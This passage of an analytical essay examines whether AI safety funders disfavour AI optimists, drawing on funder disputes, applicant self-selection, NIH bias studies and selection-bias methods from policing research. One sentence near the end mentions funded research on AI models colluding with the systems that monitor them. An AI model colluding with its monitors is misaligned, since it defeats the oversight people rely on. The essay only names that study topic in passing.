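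The table might also contain very small numbers. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Information on the 2025 Marsden Fund round* (2025) warns that a single extra success can change a panel's rate considerably. If only four optimists applied to a safety fund and one succeeded, one more grant would raise their acceptance rate from 25% to 50%. In a field this small, readers might be able to guess who the three rejected applicants were.

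## Who applies, who is invited and who stays away

Even if a funder published all its rejections along with every applicant's view of AI risk, the records would leave out the optimists who never applied. Before applying, people have to hear about the fund, see that their project fits its scope and believe they have a decent chance. For most of the money, someone at the fund also has to approach them or put out a call for proposals that suits them.

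### Before anyone reads a proposal

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* appeared on LessWrong as well as on the fund's own website, so regular LessWrong readers could have come across it by chance. A machine-learning professor who dismisses the site's warnings of AI doom would have had to search for it or hear about it from a colleague.

Some of Coefficient's calls for proposals reach a wider audience. fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026) advertised one to charities of every kind, with between $10 million and $30 million in total for projects that improve health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might transform. An optimist who expects AI to change everything for the better could apply for that money without pretending to be worried. A researcher who searched only Coefficient's AI safety grants might never find that optimist.

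Project Tailwind is much narrower. It offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and Coefficient publishes a list of the initiatives it wants. The programme filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic AI risk. An optimist with a plan for detecting when language models lie should pass this filter. Read literally, the rule would also admit someone who wants to show that the risk is exaggerated, since that subject is related to the risk. But the call is for organisations that address the risk, and few people would write a proposal in the hope that staff will read the rule so generously.

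The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives applicants a statement of Jaan Tallinn's priorities. Manifund reports that these include speed limits for AI, veto committees and off-switches, as well as AI for healthcare and AI that assists human intelligence. The first three might discourage an optimist from applying, even one whose work fits the last two.

Applicants can also see who will judge them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named nine of its twelve evaluators for 2025, including Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Irene Solaiman, who has worked mostly on AI's effects on society. Soares and Yudkowsky are both among the 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons. There is no evidence that either would mark down a good proposal from an optimist, but an optimist could understandably expect it.

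Other funders rarely wait for applications. Manifund lists 13 funders and marks the six that take general applications. Those six expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or about 8% of the roughly $1.85 billion expected from all 13. The share is approximate because some money appears in two rows and Coefficient's $1 billion covers other catastrophic risks as well as AI. Most of Coefficient's grants come from its own research, though it also runs open calls for particular kinds of work, and one of its teams takes proposals that fit its goals but none of its calls. The Astralis Foundation doesn't take unsolicited requests. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that plans to give up to $100 million this year, lets people email it but doesn't respond to most proposals.

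The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes applications, but its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* also describes an Initiative Committee, set up in 2024, that makes grants without receiving or requiring proposals.

When a funder works by invitation, its staff can pass over an optimist without rejecting anyone. They ask people they trust for names, read the work of the people named and approach the ones they like. If the people they ask don't know any optimists, no optimist will be invited, and the funder's files will contain no refusals for a researcher to study.

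### Why fear and indifference look alike

Suppose that writing a proposal takes a week, which the applicant values at $2,000, and that a grant would leave them $25,000 better off than their next-best option. Applying is worthwhile if:

chance of winning × $25,000 > $2,000

So the chance must be above 8%. Suppose too that the funder is fair and accepts 10% of applicants, whatever they think about AI.

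A wary optimist has heard that the funder dislikes people like her, and puts her chance of winning a grant at 5%. Her expected gain is $1,250, so she doesn't apply. An indifferent optimist knows that his chance is 10%, but he would rather work on something else, so the grant is worth only $15,000 to him. His expected gain is $1,500, and he doesn't apply either.

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people who could do work the funder wants, 100 are optimists. All 900 of the others apply, and 90 get grants. Only 20 of the optimists apply, and two get grants. Both groups have an acceptance rate of 10%, but optimists are 10% of the people who could have applied and about 2% of the grantees. The funder's files would look the same whether the 80 optimists who didn't apply were wary or indifferent.

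A believable promise to hide applicants' names and opinions from reviewers would help us distinguish the wary optimist from the indifferent one better than offering more money would. The promise would raise the wary optimist's estimate to 10%, so she would apply, but it wouldn't affect the indifferent one, who already expected fair treatment. If the grant were instead worth twice as much to each of them, the wary optimist's expected gain would be $2,500 and the indifferent one's $3,000, so both would apply.

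The rumour that keeps wary optimists from applying may be false, in which case the funder has done nothing wrong. Or it may be out of date. A funder that stopped discriminating years ago could keep losing optimists, because people who never apply don't find out that they would now get a fair hearing. Other optimists may not apply because they already have enough funding.

Insiders' public statements are worth considering because they are most of the information potential applicants have. Nearly all of these statements come from people with something at stake.

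### The Good Ventures exits

In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main donor, said it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default wouldn't enter new areas in the near term. Open Philanthropy cited research on whether digital minds could matter morally as an example of work its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures wouldn't fund. It apologised to the grantees affected and admitted that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk.

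Oliver Habryka thought this announcement misleading. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong and which, he said, could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money, so he was both well informed and personally affected. He said that Good Ventures had blacklisted loosely defined groups of people, and that anyone associated with certain ideas was now ineligible however good their other work was. If Good Ventures had only left some causes, an organisation that worked on several should still have been able to get money for the rest, which Habryka said wasn't happening.

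Dustin Moskovitz replied to Habryka that he had made the cuts where he had "low conviction" and saw the "highest pain potential", and that "reputational risks" was too narrow a name for the problem. He couldn't know every grantee, but he felt responsible for all of them, "reputationally or otherwise". He had first tried to deal with troublesome grants one at a time. That failed because he couldn't judge well enough from his impressions when a grant was made how it would turn out, so he cut in "broad strokes" instead. He no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance.

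This testimony is valuable because it comes from the donor himself and goes against his interest. A donor who gives up grants he thinks are probably worthwhile is basing the decision on something other than the quality of the work. But the organisations Habryka named as cut off include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic groups in the field. Moskovitz complained that rationalists welcomed people with fringe opinions so long as they were right about one unpopular thing, not that anyone was too relaxed about AI.

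In another discussion that year, Habryka went further, claiming that people who wanted Open Philanthropy's money for long-term causes had to be the sort who wouldn't say "weird or controversial stuff". He thought nobody would tell them this, and those who didn't pick up on it would get less and less money. If he was right, some people would have learned to keep quiet or stay away without leaving any record of it.

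He called this partly speculation, and he named two organisations he admired, FAR AI and AI Impacts, that Open Philanthropy had funded fairly recently. Another commenter suggested a more mundane explanation, that AI safety was a small field with few exciting projects and Open Philanthropy wasn't funding much technical work by anybody. Habryka replied that it was still by far the biggest funder, with roughly $50 million a year for technical research alone.

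Moskovitz also accepted, based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, that his decisions had had a "chilling effect". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. An effect on staff matters at least as much as one on applicants, because staff choose which grants to recommend. A programme officer who expects the donor to object may never write to a controversial researcher.

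Habryka's best guess was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz made a grant less likely. His own later history counts somewhat against this. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, lists Moskovitz among the funders of its first round, and his share was about $5 million, according to Manifund's account of the launch post. Moskovitz is evidently willing to work with some people who have attacked his giving, though Habryka is unusually prominent and an unknown critic might fare worse.

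### Right-of-centre policy work

The dispute over right-of-centre AI policy work shows how hard it is to tell whether a funder lacks good applicants or deters them. Habryka claimed in 2024 that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", and guessed that this was because Moskovitz was active in the Democratic Party. Luke Muehlhauser acknowledged that Good Ventures had limits in this area but said they were far less strict than Habryka claimed.

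Muehlhauser said the limits shouldn't affect people's plans much. His team had searched for right-of-centre projects for years, and the other donors it advised had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for the work. But the team had found only a few that it expected to reduce catastrophic risk enough to be worth funding, which he attributed to a lack of good projects. Habryka thought Muehlhauser never met most of the people who could do the work well, partly because of choices that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had made.

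They were describing the same short list of grantees. Muehlhauser's search is evidence against bias, since his team looked for applicants instead of waiting for them. But he also said that most people in AI policy were left of centre and had mostly left-of-centre contacts. A search that starts from those contacts will tend to miss the people Habryka had in mind. The other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, so a conservative founder who heard "we'll try to find you someone else" might reasonably have chosen other work.

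They also disagreed about how much the other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share could be much lower in AI policy. If Good Ventures turned down an applicant in that field, other donors were therefore more likely to fund the work than Habryka's overall figure suggests.

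Another commenter pointed out that when one funder is so dominant, people need to know what it won't fund, or they may plan careers around grants they will never get. Someone who learned early that the funder wouldn't support their niche could take a well-paid job and donate to the work instead.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, as well as work on digital minds, case by case. The change allows a rough test of whether the old limits had kept good founders away. If they had, more of those founders should have come forward once they heard the news, whereas if there were few of them, the announcement should have made little difference. Someone with Coefficient's files could compare the periods before and after, although the politics of AI and the amount of money available have also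 changed a great deal since.

A similar comparison would be harder for AI optimists because no safety-aligned funder has announced a limit on them that it could later lift, or described spending years looking for them.

### What a refusal reveals

Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy turned down the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that the fact that it had declined them "says nothing about why we declined to fund them". Often, he said, the staff thought a project was good but believed another team or funder should support it, or had other priorities that quarter. He said most of the guesses he had heard about particular refusals were wrong.

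A rejection that gives no reason neither shows nor rules out bias against AI optimists. It also leaves applicants to guess at the reason, and a suspicion of bias can keep people from applying whether or not it is correct.

Muehlhauser also wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded "hundreds of people who disagree with us in a major way". He said they disagreed about fundamental premises, including whether AI poses a risk of global catastrophe at all. He had overseen many of the grants, so he was in a position to know. An optimist who believed him would have much less reason to stay away.

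He linked to only one example, though, and the claim is broad. Someone who thinks Open Philanthropy badly underestimated the danger also disagrees with it in a major way about a fundamental premise. The hundreds could include dozens of optimists or only a handful, and the rest could be pessimists and people who expect slow progress. He offers reassurance, but a list of names, or even a count by type of disagreement, would be evidence.

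### The complaint that the funder was too calm

In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of the opposite fault, expecting AI too late and fearing it too little. He cites a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra put the median arrival of human-level AI about 30 years away, and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the sort of worldview in these reports would decide whether his institute got money. He took this as advice to argue from the funder's premises if he wanted a grant.

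Yudkowsky founded the institute, so he has an obvious interest, but he asked people who knew more to correct him. If he remembers correctly, the pressure was to conform to a less alarmed view. Judging by Open Philanthropy's published views, optimists had less to fear than people who thought catastrophe more likely than not. An optimist who put the risk at 1% would have been four percentage points from Carlsmith's figure, while the pessimists would have been at least 45 points away.

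Yudkowsky also sets a demanding standard of proof. He wants to know whether anyone with shorter timelines and a higher estimate of doom had real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT came out. It isn't enough for him that Open Philanthropy allowed internal debate, or that dissenters gave talks and went to the parties. Optimists could reasonably ask the same question about optimists. Prizes and grants to people like Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose show that the funder tolerated optimists, but not that an optimist ever decided where much of its money went.

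Rohin Shah, who used to work at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy funded, replied to Yudkowsky. He agreed that in about 2020 Open Philanthropy expected advanced AI in roughly 30 years and put the chance of ruin at roughly 10%. But he didn't think these views made much difference to its grants for technical research, because people in the field usually concentrate on scenarios where AI comes soon and is dangerous, which they think they can do more to influence. A funder that considered disaster unlikely would still pay for work aimed at preventing it.

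That reasoning answers Yudkowsky better than it would reassure an optimist. If grantmakers plan for dangerous scenarios regardless of how likely they think those are, a project that matters only if AI turns out to be fairly safe will struggle to get funded, even if the grantmaker privately expects that outcome. Staff would be judging the project by which scenarios they think are worth preparing for, and the applicant's opinions might play no part.

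Shah expected Yudkowsky to object that researchers would have changed their beliefs to please the funder. He said that Open Philanthropy cared a lot about preventing this. While he was at the center, he once asked someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". Shah found this frustrating and told them that he and his colleagues had strong opinions of their own and wouldn't adopt the funder's without questioning them.

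Shah isn't a neutral witness either, since Open Philanthropy funded his group and his estimate of the danger from AI is low by LessWrong's standards. Someone whose views already resemble the funder's is less likely to notice pressure to share them. He conceded that some researchers may have conformed anyway. He also saw much deference to Open Philanthropy in some communities, and attributed it more to the funder's reputation for good thinking than to its money.

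When a funder withholds its opinions, grantees who already talk to the staff can argue with them about it, as Shah did, but outsiders have to guess what the funder wants, using its reports, its past grants and gossip. Another commenter in the same discussion recalled a private event in 2018 where people close to Open Philanthropy said they took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that saying so openly would attract others to AI without making them worry about the risk. Someone who had read only the published reports would have had an incomplete picture of what the funder's circle believed.

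Not everyone shares Shah's impression of the staff. In the 2024 discussion where Habryka made his claims, a second critic said that Open Philanthropy had an "intellectual monoculture" and put pressure on people around it to "stay in line". This critic objected less than Habryka to a funder playing politics, but described a culture in which people habitually checked with others before saying or doing anything, and criticised action much more readily than inaction. The critic mainly complained that Open Philanthropy had tried to restrain people who wanted to warn policymakers bluntly about AI, but allowed that some of this caution may have prevented harm.

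Like Yudkowsky, this critic thinks the pressure made people sound less alarmed. Shah and the critic may both be right, since a research group in Berkeley and a campaigner hoping to brief politicians would have had different experiences with the funder. Neither describes an optimist toning down a proposal to get money. It could still happen, because most people in these discussions are deeply involved in AI safety, and an optimist who gave up on the funders years ago would have little reason to join an argument about them on LessWrong.

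### A grant withdrawn over public statements

In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, over public statements. It had announced the recommendation three days earlier, with the rest of its main round. Manifund quotes SFF as calling the statements "objectionable" and "disturbing". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders wouldn't pay the rest of the money.

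Wentworth got through SFF's whole process, then lost the money because of things he had said publicly. SFF did not cite the quality of his research as a reason. The case shows that a safety-aligned funder will take back money over public statements. Nothing ties his statements to optimism about AI, though, so the case doesn't show whether a funder would do the same over an estimate of extinction risk.

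Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs SFF's rounds, has also set general limits on speech. It doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI. Manifund doesn't connect these limits with Wentworth. The limits seem more likely to exclude people who are furious about AI than people who think it is safe, although a scathing critic of the safety movement could worry about the second limit.

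Ethan Ashkie, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund in the same round never went ahead. The company also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effect was in dispute. It says that this panel's advice wasn't binding and that it was wrong to say earlier that the panel could approve or veto grants. Only four of the nine organisations are publicly known, and applicants can't tell whether any of the others objected to their work.

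SFF's list no longer mentions Wentworth, but people thinking of applying next year may well remember what happened to him. Those who post bluntly online, whether optimists or pessimists, could decide that the application isn't worth a week's work.

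## What studies of other funders could detect

Researchers have tested much larger funders for bias by race, gender and field, using records or experiments that provide far more information than a list of winners. Many of them studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. None of these studies covered applicants' views on AI. A safety-aligned funder could copy the methods, but it may have too few applicants to detect bias.

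### Comparing applicants in the files

In 2011 the economist Donna Ginther, Raynard Kington and colleagues compared the success rates of Black and white scientists who applied for R01 grants, which the NIH awards for projects that scientists propose themselves. *NIH Uncovers Racial Disparity in Grant Awards* (Kaiser, 2011) reports that Black scientists submitted 1,149 of the 83,188 applications and won 185 grants, but would have won 337 at white scientists' success rate.

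The success rates were 16% and 29%. The team then used regression to estimate how much factors such as training, publications and previous grants usually help an applicant, and what gap would remain between applicants who matched on all of them. The gap shrank only from 13 percentage points to 10.

Those 10 points included the effects of anything the team had measured badly or not at all, as well as any bias. In *Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards*, Ginther, Basner and colleagues (2018) went back to 2,397 biographies that applicants had submitted to examine their publications in more detail. According to Prakash, Lee and Erosheva (2026), in *Causal decomposition of Black-white disparities in NIH's selection of proposals for panel discussion*, differences in publication records accounted for roughly half of the funding gap. Anyone who had attributed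 the whole unexplained gap to discrimination in 2011 would have had to retract much of that claim.

The next explanation was that the two groups proposed different work, which is also likely to be true of AI optimists and pessimists. *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) used software to sort 157,549 applications into 150 topics by the similarity of their wording. Success rates ranged from 7.5% for a topic about ovaries and fertility to 28.7% for one about smell. More than a third of Black scientists' applications fell into eight topics, six of which had below-average success rates. Topic choice explained over 20% of the funding gap after the team allowed for applicants' earlier achievements and other differences. But Black scientists also did worse than white scientists who chose the same topics.

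Hoppe and colleagues suspected that reviewers liked some topics better than others. Michael Lauer, who had worked on that study, tested the idea with three other colleagues in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021). They found that reviewers were about as keen on the topics Black scientists favoured as on other topics, but that proposals on those topics tended to go to institutes with lower success rates. The NIH makes grants through 24 institutes and centres, and some have far more money per application than others. The eye institute, for example, funded 15.5% of first-time applications, while the arthritis institute funded 6.1%.

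Optimists could lose out in the same way if they mostly applied to a programme with little money. At a private funder, though, this explanation wouldn't rule out bias. The same people may set programme budgets and judge applicants, and a low opinion of optimists' arguments could affect both decisions.

Application files can also show where in the process a gap appears. NIH reviewers first give each proposal a preliminary score, then a panel discusses roughly the better half, and finally an institute decides what to fund. Hoppe and colleagues found that the institutes treated equally well-scored proposals alike, so the gap between white and Black scientists had arisen earlier. Prakash and colleagues found that panels discussed 56% of white scientists' applications and 44% of Black scientists'. They estimated that this difference would have remained if the two groups had the same mix of career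 stages, institutions or other characteristics, and that only equalising the preliminary scores would have closed it. The study did not establish why those scores differed.

For researchers to repeat this work with a safety-aligned funder, the funder would have to release each application's topic, scores and outcome, along with a code for the applicant's opinion of AI. The data Prakash and colleagues used are a good model. They are public, and they include all R01 applications from Black scientists in the period but only a sample of those from white scientists. Sampling the larger group saves work when the other group is small.

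Most AI safety funders receive too few applications for a comparison of acceptance rates to reliably detect a gap proportionally as large as the NIH's. About 41 optimists might have applied to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023–24. A gap of that size would have cut their acceptance rate from 19% to less than 11%, and the comparison would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 150 optimists, or 3,000 applications in total if optimists made up 5% of the pool.

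Reviewers' scores would help, because they distinguish narrow rejections from clear ones. If the bias lowered every optimist's score by the same amount, comparing the scores of the same 41 people would detect it about two-thirds of the time. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analysed a far larger sample of 38,250 scored reports on 12,294 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation.

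Funders should also record whether reviewers were judging the project or the person. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of how agencies choose what to fund, women in academia apply for fewer grants than men but usually succeed about as often, except when reviewers focus on the quality of the researcher. Safety funders often back people as much as projects, and a dislike of someone's opinions could most easily affect decisions when reviewers are judging the person.

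### Changing the applicant on a real proposal

Someone can always suggest another factor that a regression should have adjusted for. An experiment avoids this problem because reviewers see the same proposal attributed to different applicants.

Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, used 48 real proposals, half of which the NIH had funded at the first attempt. They replaced each applicant's name with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Then they paid 412 scientists $300 each to review three proposals on the NIH's nine-point scale. Each reviewer saw two proposals from supposed white men and only one from anyone else, to make the study's purpose less obvious.

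The white men scored no better than the others. Because a small study can miss a real difference, the team also ran a test that ruled out a gap of half a point, a quarter of the difference between its stronger and weaker proposals. The team then reanalysed the data in 4,536 ways, and nearly all gave the same result.

Something other than reviewer prejudice may therefore explain much of the NIH's racial gap, but the experiment covered only the first reading of a proposal. Panel discussions or funding decisions could still be biased. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and may have tried harder than usual to be fair. Later work suggests that any bias doesn't always favour the expected group. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, reviewers treated proposals with weaknesses more kindly when the applicant was a woman.

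Since a name can't suggest a view about extinction the way it can suggest race, an AI version could add a sentence to the applicant's biography saying that they put the risk at 1% in one copy and 30% in another. The applicant would have to be fictional and obscure, because grantmakers in the field would recognize someone like Nora Belrose. Even then, reviewers might search for the applicant. Forscher and colleagues dropped 34 people who had discovered that a name was invented or had looked up a paper listed in an applicant's biography.

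The funder would need to let its evaluators take part and ask past applicants for permission to use their proposals. It might not need to hand over rejected proposals. The NIH doesn't publish its rejected proposals, so Forscher and colleagues asked scientists who had eventually won a grant for the earlier version that had failed. Several winners of the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round also began with weaker proposals, and researchers could ask them for those.

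A shortage of evaluators would be a bigger problem than a shortage of applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, its Speculation Grants programme, Lightcone Commons and Grantmaking.ai have about 70 evaluators in total, assuming no overlap. Suppose 60 of them each scored ten proposals, and scores typically varied by 1.7 points for reasons unrelated to the applicant's opinions. If half the proposals came from optimists, the experiment could reliably detect a gap of about 0.4 points between optimists' scores and other applicants' scores. But five declared optimists among ten proposals would look very odd. With one optimist per evaluator, as in Forscher's design, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.65 points.

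A funder that didn't want to deceive anyone could hide applicants' names from reviewers instead. One award for young scientists showed reviewers the names on first-stage letters in 2017–2020 and hid them from 2021. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* reports that applicants from prestigious institutions had less of an advantage after the change. Other funders could easily do the same, but hiding a name doesn't hide opinions stated in the proposal. Comparing different years can also pick up other changes, so hiding the names on a random half of the applications in the same round would be better.

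### Choosing reviewers at random

A grantmaker who rejects an optimist will often say that the proposal was weak. It may have been, or it may have seemed weak because it started from unfamiliar assumptions. Randomly assigning reviewers can help tell these explanations apart, because a difference between two groups of reviewers then can't be the result of one group getting worse proposals.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition the researchers ran at an American medical school for research ideas on hormone-related disease. The researchers gave each of 142 evaluators 15 proposals chosen at random from 150, with the names removed. Medical research has a standard list of subject keywords, so they could measure how closely each proposal matched an evaluator's publications.

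Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower out of ten than the most distant evaluators did. They think this is because experts notice more faults. If so, AI safety researchers may be tougher on safety proposals than outsiders would be, whatever the applicant believes.

The team also measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. Proposals with a little novelty scored higher, but the most novel fifth scored markedly lower. Because novelty can't be randomly assigned, the team couldn't rule out that very novel proposals were worse investments. Still, an optimist whose project rejects the field's usual assumptions could get a low score from a reviewer who doesn't know the applicant's views on extinction.

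Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Boudreau about how evaluators treat work close to their own. An earlier draft (Li 2013) found that NIH reviewers favoured projects in their own area. But NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in committee, while Boudreau's evaluators worked alone and saw no names. The results may differ because reviewers are harder on ideas they know well but more generous to colleagues they know.

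Li tried to separate favouritism from expertise, since a reviewer who backs a colleague may just know that the colleague is good. The method relies on panels having both permanent and temporary members. According to Li's appendix, applicants cited by the same number of panel members were of similar quality, whether those members were permanent or temporary. If permanent members have more influence and the applicants they had cited do better, favouritism is a more likely explanation than quality. Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about their own area, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. Replacing them with neutral outsiders could therefore make the grants worse.

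That complicates the case for having sceptics of AI risk judge AI safety proposals. To find out whether sceptics would choose better or worse, a funder would have to release reviewers' identities and scores, and track what both funded and rejected applicants achieved. The NIH can look at publications and citations, but AI safety has no agreed measure of success, and an optimist and a pessimist might disagree about whether a finished project had been worth funding. Li's method would also need many more review panels than any safety funder has.

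Boudreau's design is more practical. A funder could recruit optimistic evaluators and randomly assign proposals to them and to its usual evaluators. If five optimists and five usual evaluators scored each of the roughly 29 proposals that optimists might have sent to Grantmaking.ai, the 290 scores could reveal a difference of about 0.6 points between the two groups. The comparison would adjust for how generously each evaluator scored other applicants. A difference would show that evaluators' opinions affected their scores, but not which group was being unfair.

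The evaluators shouldn't be able to see one another's scores, as Grantmaking.ai's reviewers could. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise it after seeing praise. A hostile reviewer could therefore lower other evaluators' scores more than a friendly one could raise them.

Some of this analysis is possible without data on rejected applications. *Analysis by Gender and Race and Ethnicity of Reviewers and Awardees* covers 146 awards by the US Veterans Health Administration. The odds that a winner was a woman were about five times higher on the panels with the most women than on those with the fewest, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 16 times. However, applicants weren't randomly assigned to panels. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already publishes how much each of its panels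 recommended, so a researcher could compare how those panels treated AI optimists.

### Asking grantmakers what they would do

All the studies so far concern who the applicants were or what they studied. The closest evidence on bias against opinions is a survey by Inbar and Lammers (2012), *Political Diversity in Social and Personality Psychology*. They emailed 1,939 psychologists, and only 6% of respondents called themselves conservative overall. The survey asked how much it would count against a grant application if it seemed to take a "politically conservative perspective", on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). About 24% chose 4 ("somewhat") or higher, and 37% expected their colleagues to do so. The more liberal respondents were, the more willing they said they were to discriminate.

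Only 292 people, 15% of those contacted, took part in this survey. The National Association of Scholars pointed out that respondents were predicting their behaviour in a hypothetical situation, not reporting what they had done, and that nobody asked them about discrimination against liberals. Some respondents may have objected to any politics in a grant proposal. Inbar and Lammers replied that liberals and conservatives should then have objected equally, and suspected that respondents had understated their bias. Some psychologists who wrote commentaries on the paper also questioned its methods, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

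The grant question concerned the perspective of the proposal rather than the beliefs of the person who wrote it, so it also doesn't quite measure viewpoint bias. A question about hiring comes closer. Asked to choose between two equally qualified job candidates, 37.5% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat inclined to favour the more liberal one.

These answers are a good reason not to assume that Forscher's reassuring result would hold for opinions. Most scientists agree that an applicant's race has nothing to do with the quality of a proposal, but many think that an applicant's beliefs do. Inbar and Lammers accept that geologists needn't welcome a colleague who thinks the earth is flat, but argue that political beliefs often aren't true or false in that way. A safety funder couldn't rely on this argument, because the chance that AI will kill everyone is a question of fact. A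 grantmaker could sincerely see an estimate of 1% as poor judgement. Marking down an equally good proposal for that reason would still be viewpoint bias, but the grantmaker might not recognise it.

A safety funder could repeat the survey without releasing any applications, by letting its staff and evaluators answer anonymously. The questions should cover an applicant who puts the risk at 90% as well as one who puts it at 1%. The field has few grantmakers, so the estimate would be imprecise. If 24% of 60 respondents admitted some bias, the true figure for people like them could be anywhere from about 13% to 35%.

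### When the records begin too late

Discrimination can go undetected even in complete application files if someone has already decided who gets into them. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) explains the problem using police records, which cover the people officers stop but not those they see but don't stop.

In a hypothetical example, officers see 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians, and 20 in each group are behaving dangerously. They stop all the dangerous people. They also stop 60 harmless Black pedestrians but no harmless white ones. They use force on half of the dangerous people, whatever their race, and on a tenth of the harmless people they stop.

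| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| People seen | 100 | 100 |
| People stopped | 20 | 80 |
| Force used | 10 | 16 |
| Force as a share of stops | 50% | 20% |
| Force as a share of people seen | 10% | 16% |

Black pedestrians were more likely to experience force. A researcher with only the records of stops would conclude that the police were rougher with white people, because the many needless stops of Black pedestrians lower the share of their stops that involved force.

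Knox and colleagues applied this reasoning to New York's records for 2003–2013. Ignoring bias in the stops, they estimated that the police had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of their race; correcting for it raised the estimate to about 56,000. The estimated share of force against them that was discriminatory rose from 10% to 39%. The correction depends on an outside estimate that roughly a third of the stops wouldn't have happened if the person had been white. *Corrigendum* (2026) reports that a coding error had put this figure at 35% instead of 32% for Black civilians, and that fixing it changes some results slightly but none of the conclusions.

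*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) argues that the problem doesn't ruin all such studies. It considers prosecutors who decide whether to charge someone after reading only a police report. A researcher could ask whether they would have charged the same person if the report had given a different race. Because this question is only about the prosecutors, it can be answered even if the arrests were biased. But the researcher needs to see everything the prosecutors saw, and the answer won't reveal anything about the arrests.

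A fund that takes open applications and judges them on paper resembles those prosecutors, so researchers could use its files to test its decisions fairly. Coefficient Giving is more like the police, since its staff find most grantees themselves. Nearly all the grants it conditionally approves go ahead. A study that started from conditional approvals would therefore find that optimists and pessimists succeeded almost equally often, even if staff had approached every competent pessimist and only the most brilliant optimists.

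The best remedy is an independent record of everyone who could have been chosen. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, so the researchers knew how fast people were driving whether or not the police stopped them. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket. A researcher could similarly list everyone who had published relevant AI research, classify their opinions and see which of them Coefficient funded. But research quality can't be measured the way speed can, and the list wouldn't show who wanted a grant.

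Coefficient could do better by logging every person and project its staff seriously considered, and why they dropped those they didn't fund. If staff dropped nine for every grant they made, the 232 grants of 2025 would imply about 2,300 entries, about 115 of them optimists if optimists made up 5%. At that 10% success rate, Coefficient would need about 300 optimists to have a good chance of detecting a gap like the NIH's, so it would have to keep the log for two or three years.

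## Money outside the grant lists: salaries, industry and venture capital

Even a complete log of everyone Coefficient Giving considered would leave out most of the people paid from its grants. It mainly supports organisations, which spend much of the money on salaries and decide whom to hire. When Open Philanthropy funded Nora Belrose's work at EleutherAI, it said that Belrose would hire other researchers but didn't name them. An optimist could be paid from safety grants for years without applying for one or appearing in a grant database.

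Some of the money passes through several organisations before it reaches individuals. Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that ran the article on AI safety's insularity, but Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. To find the writers, a researcher would have to trace the money from Coefficient to Tarbell, then to Transformer and its staff, who "do not agree on everything", according to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*. Money also reaches individuals through universities. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* reports that its faculty have received more than $800,000 from Coefficient for work on problems such as AI models colluding with the systems that monitor them. Grants like these often pay students and assistants as well as professors.

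The organisations a funder supports choose their own staff, so a funder that disliked optimists could still pay several of them, and a fair funder could pay none if those organisations hire only people who share their worries about AI.

### Epoch AI's sceptics

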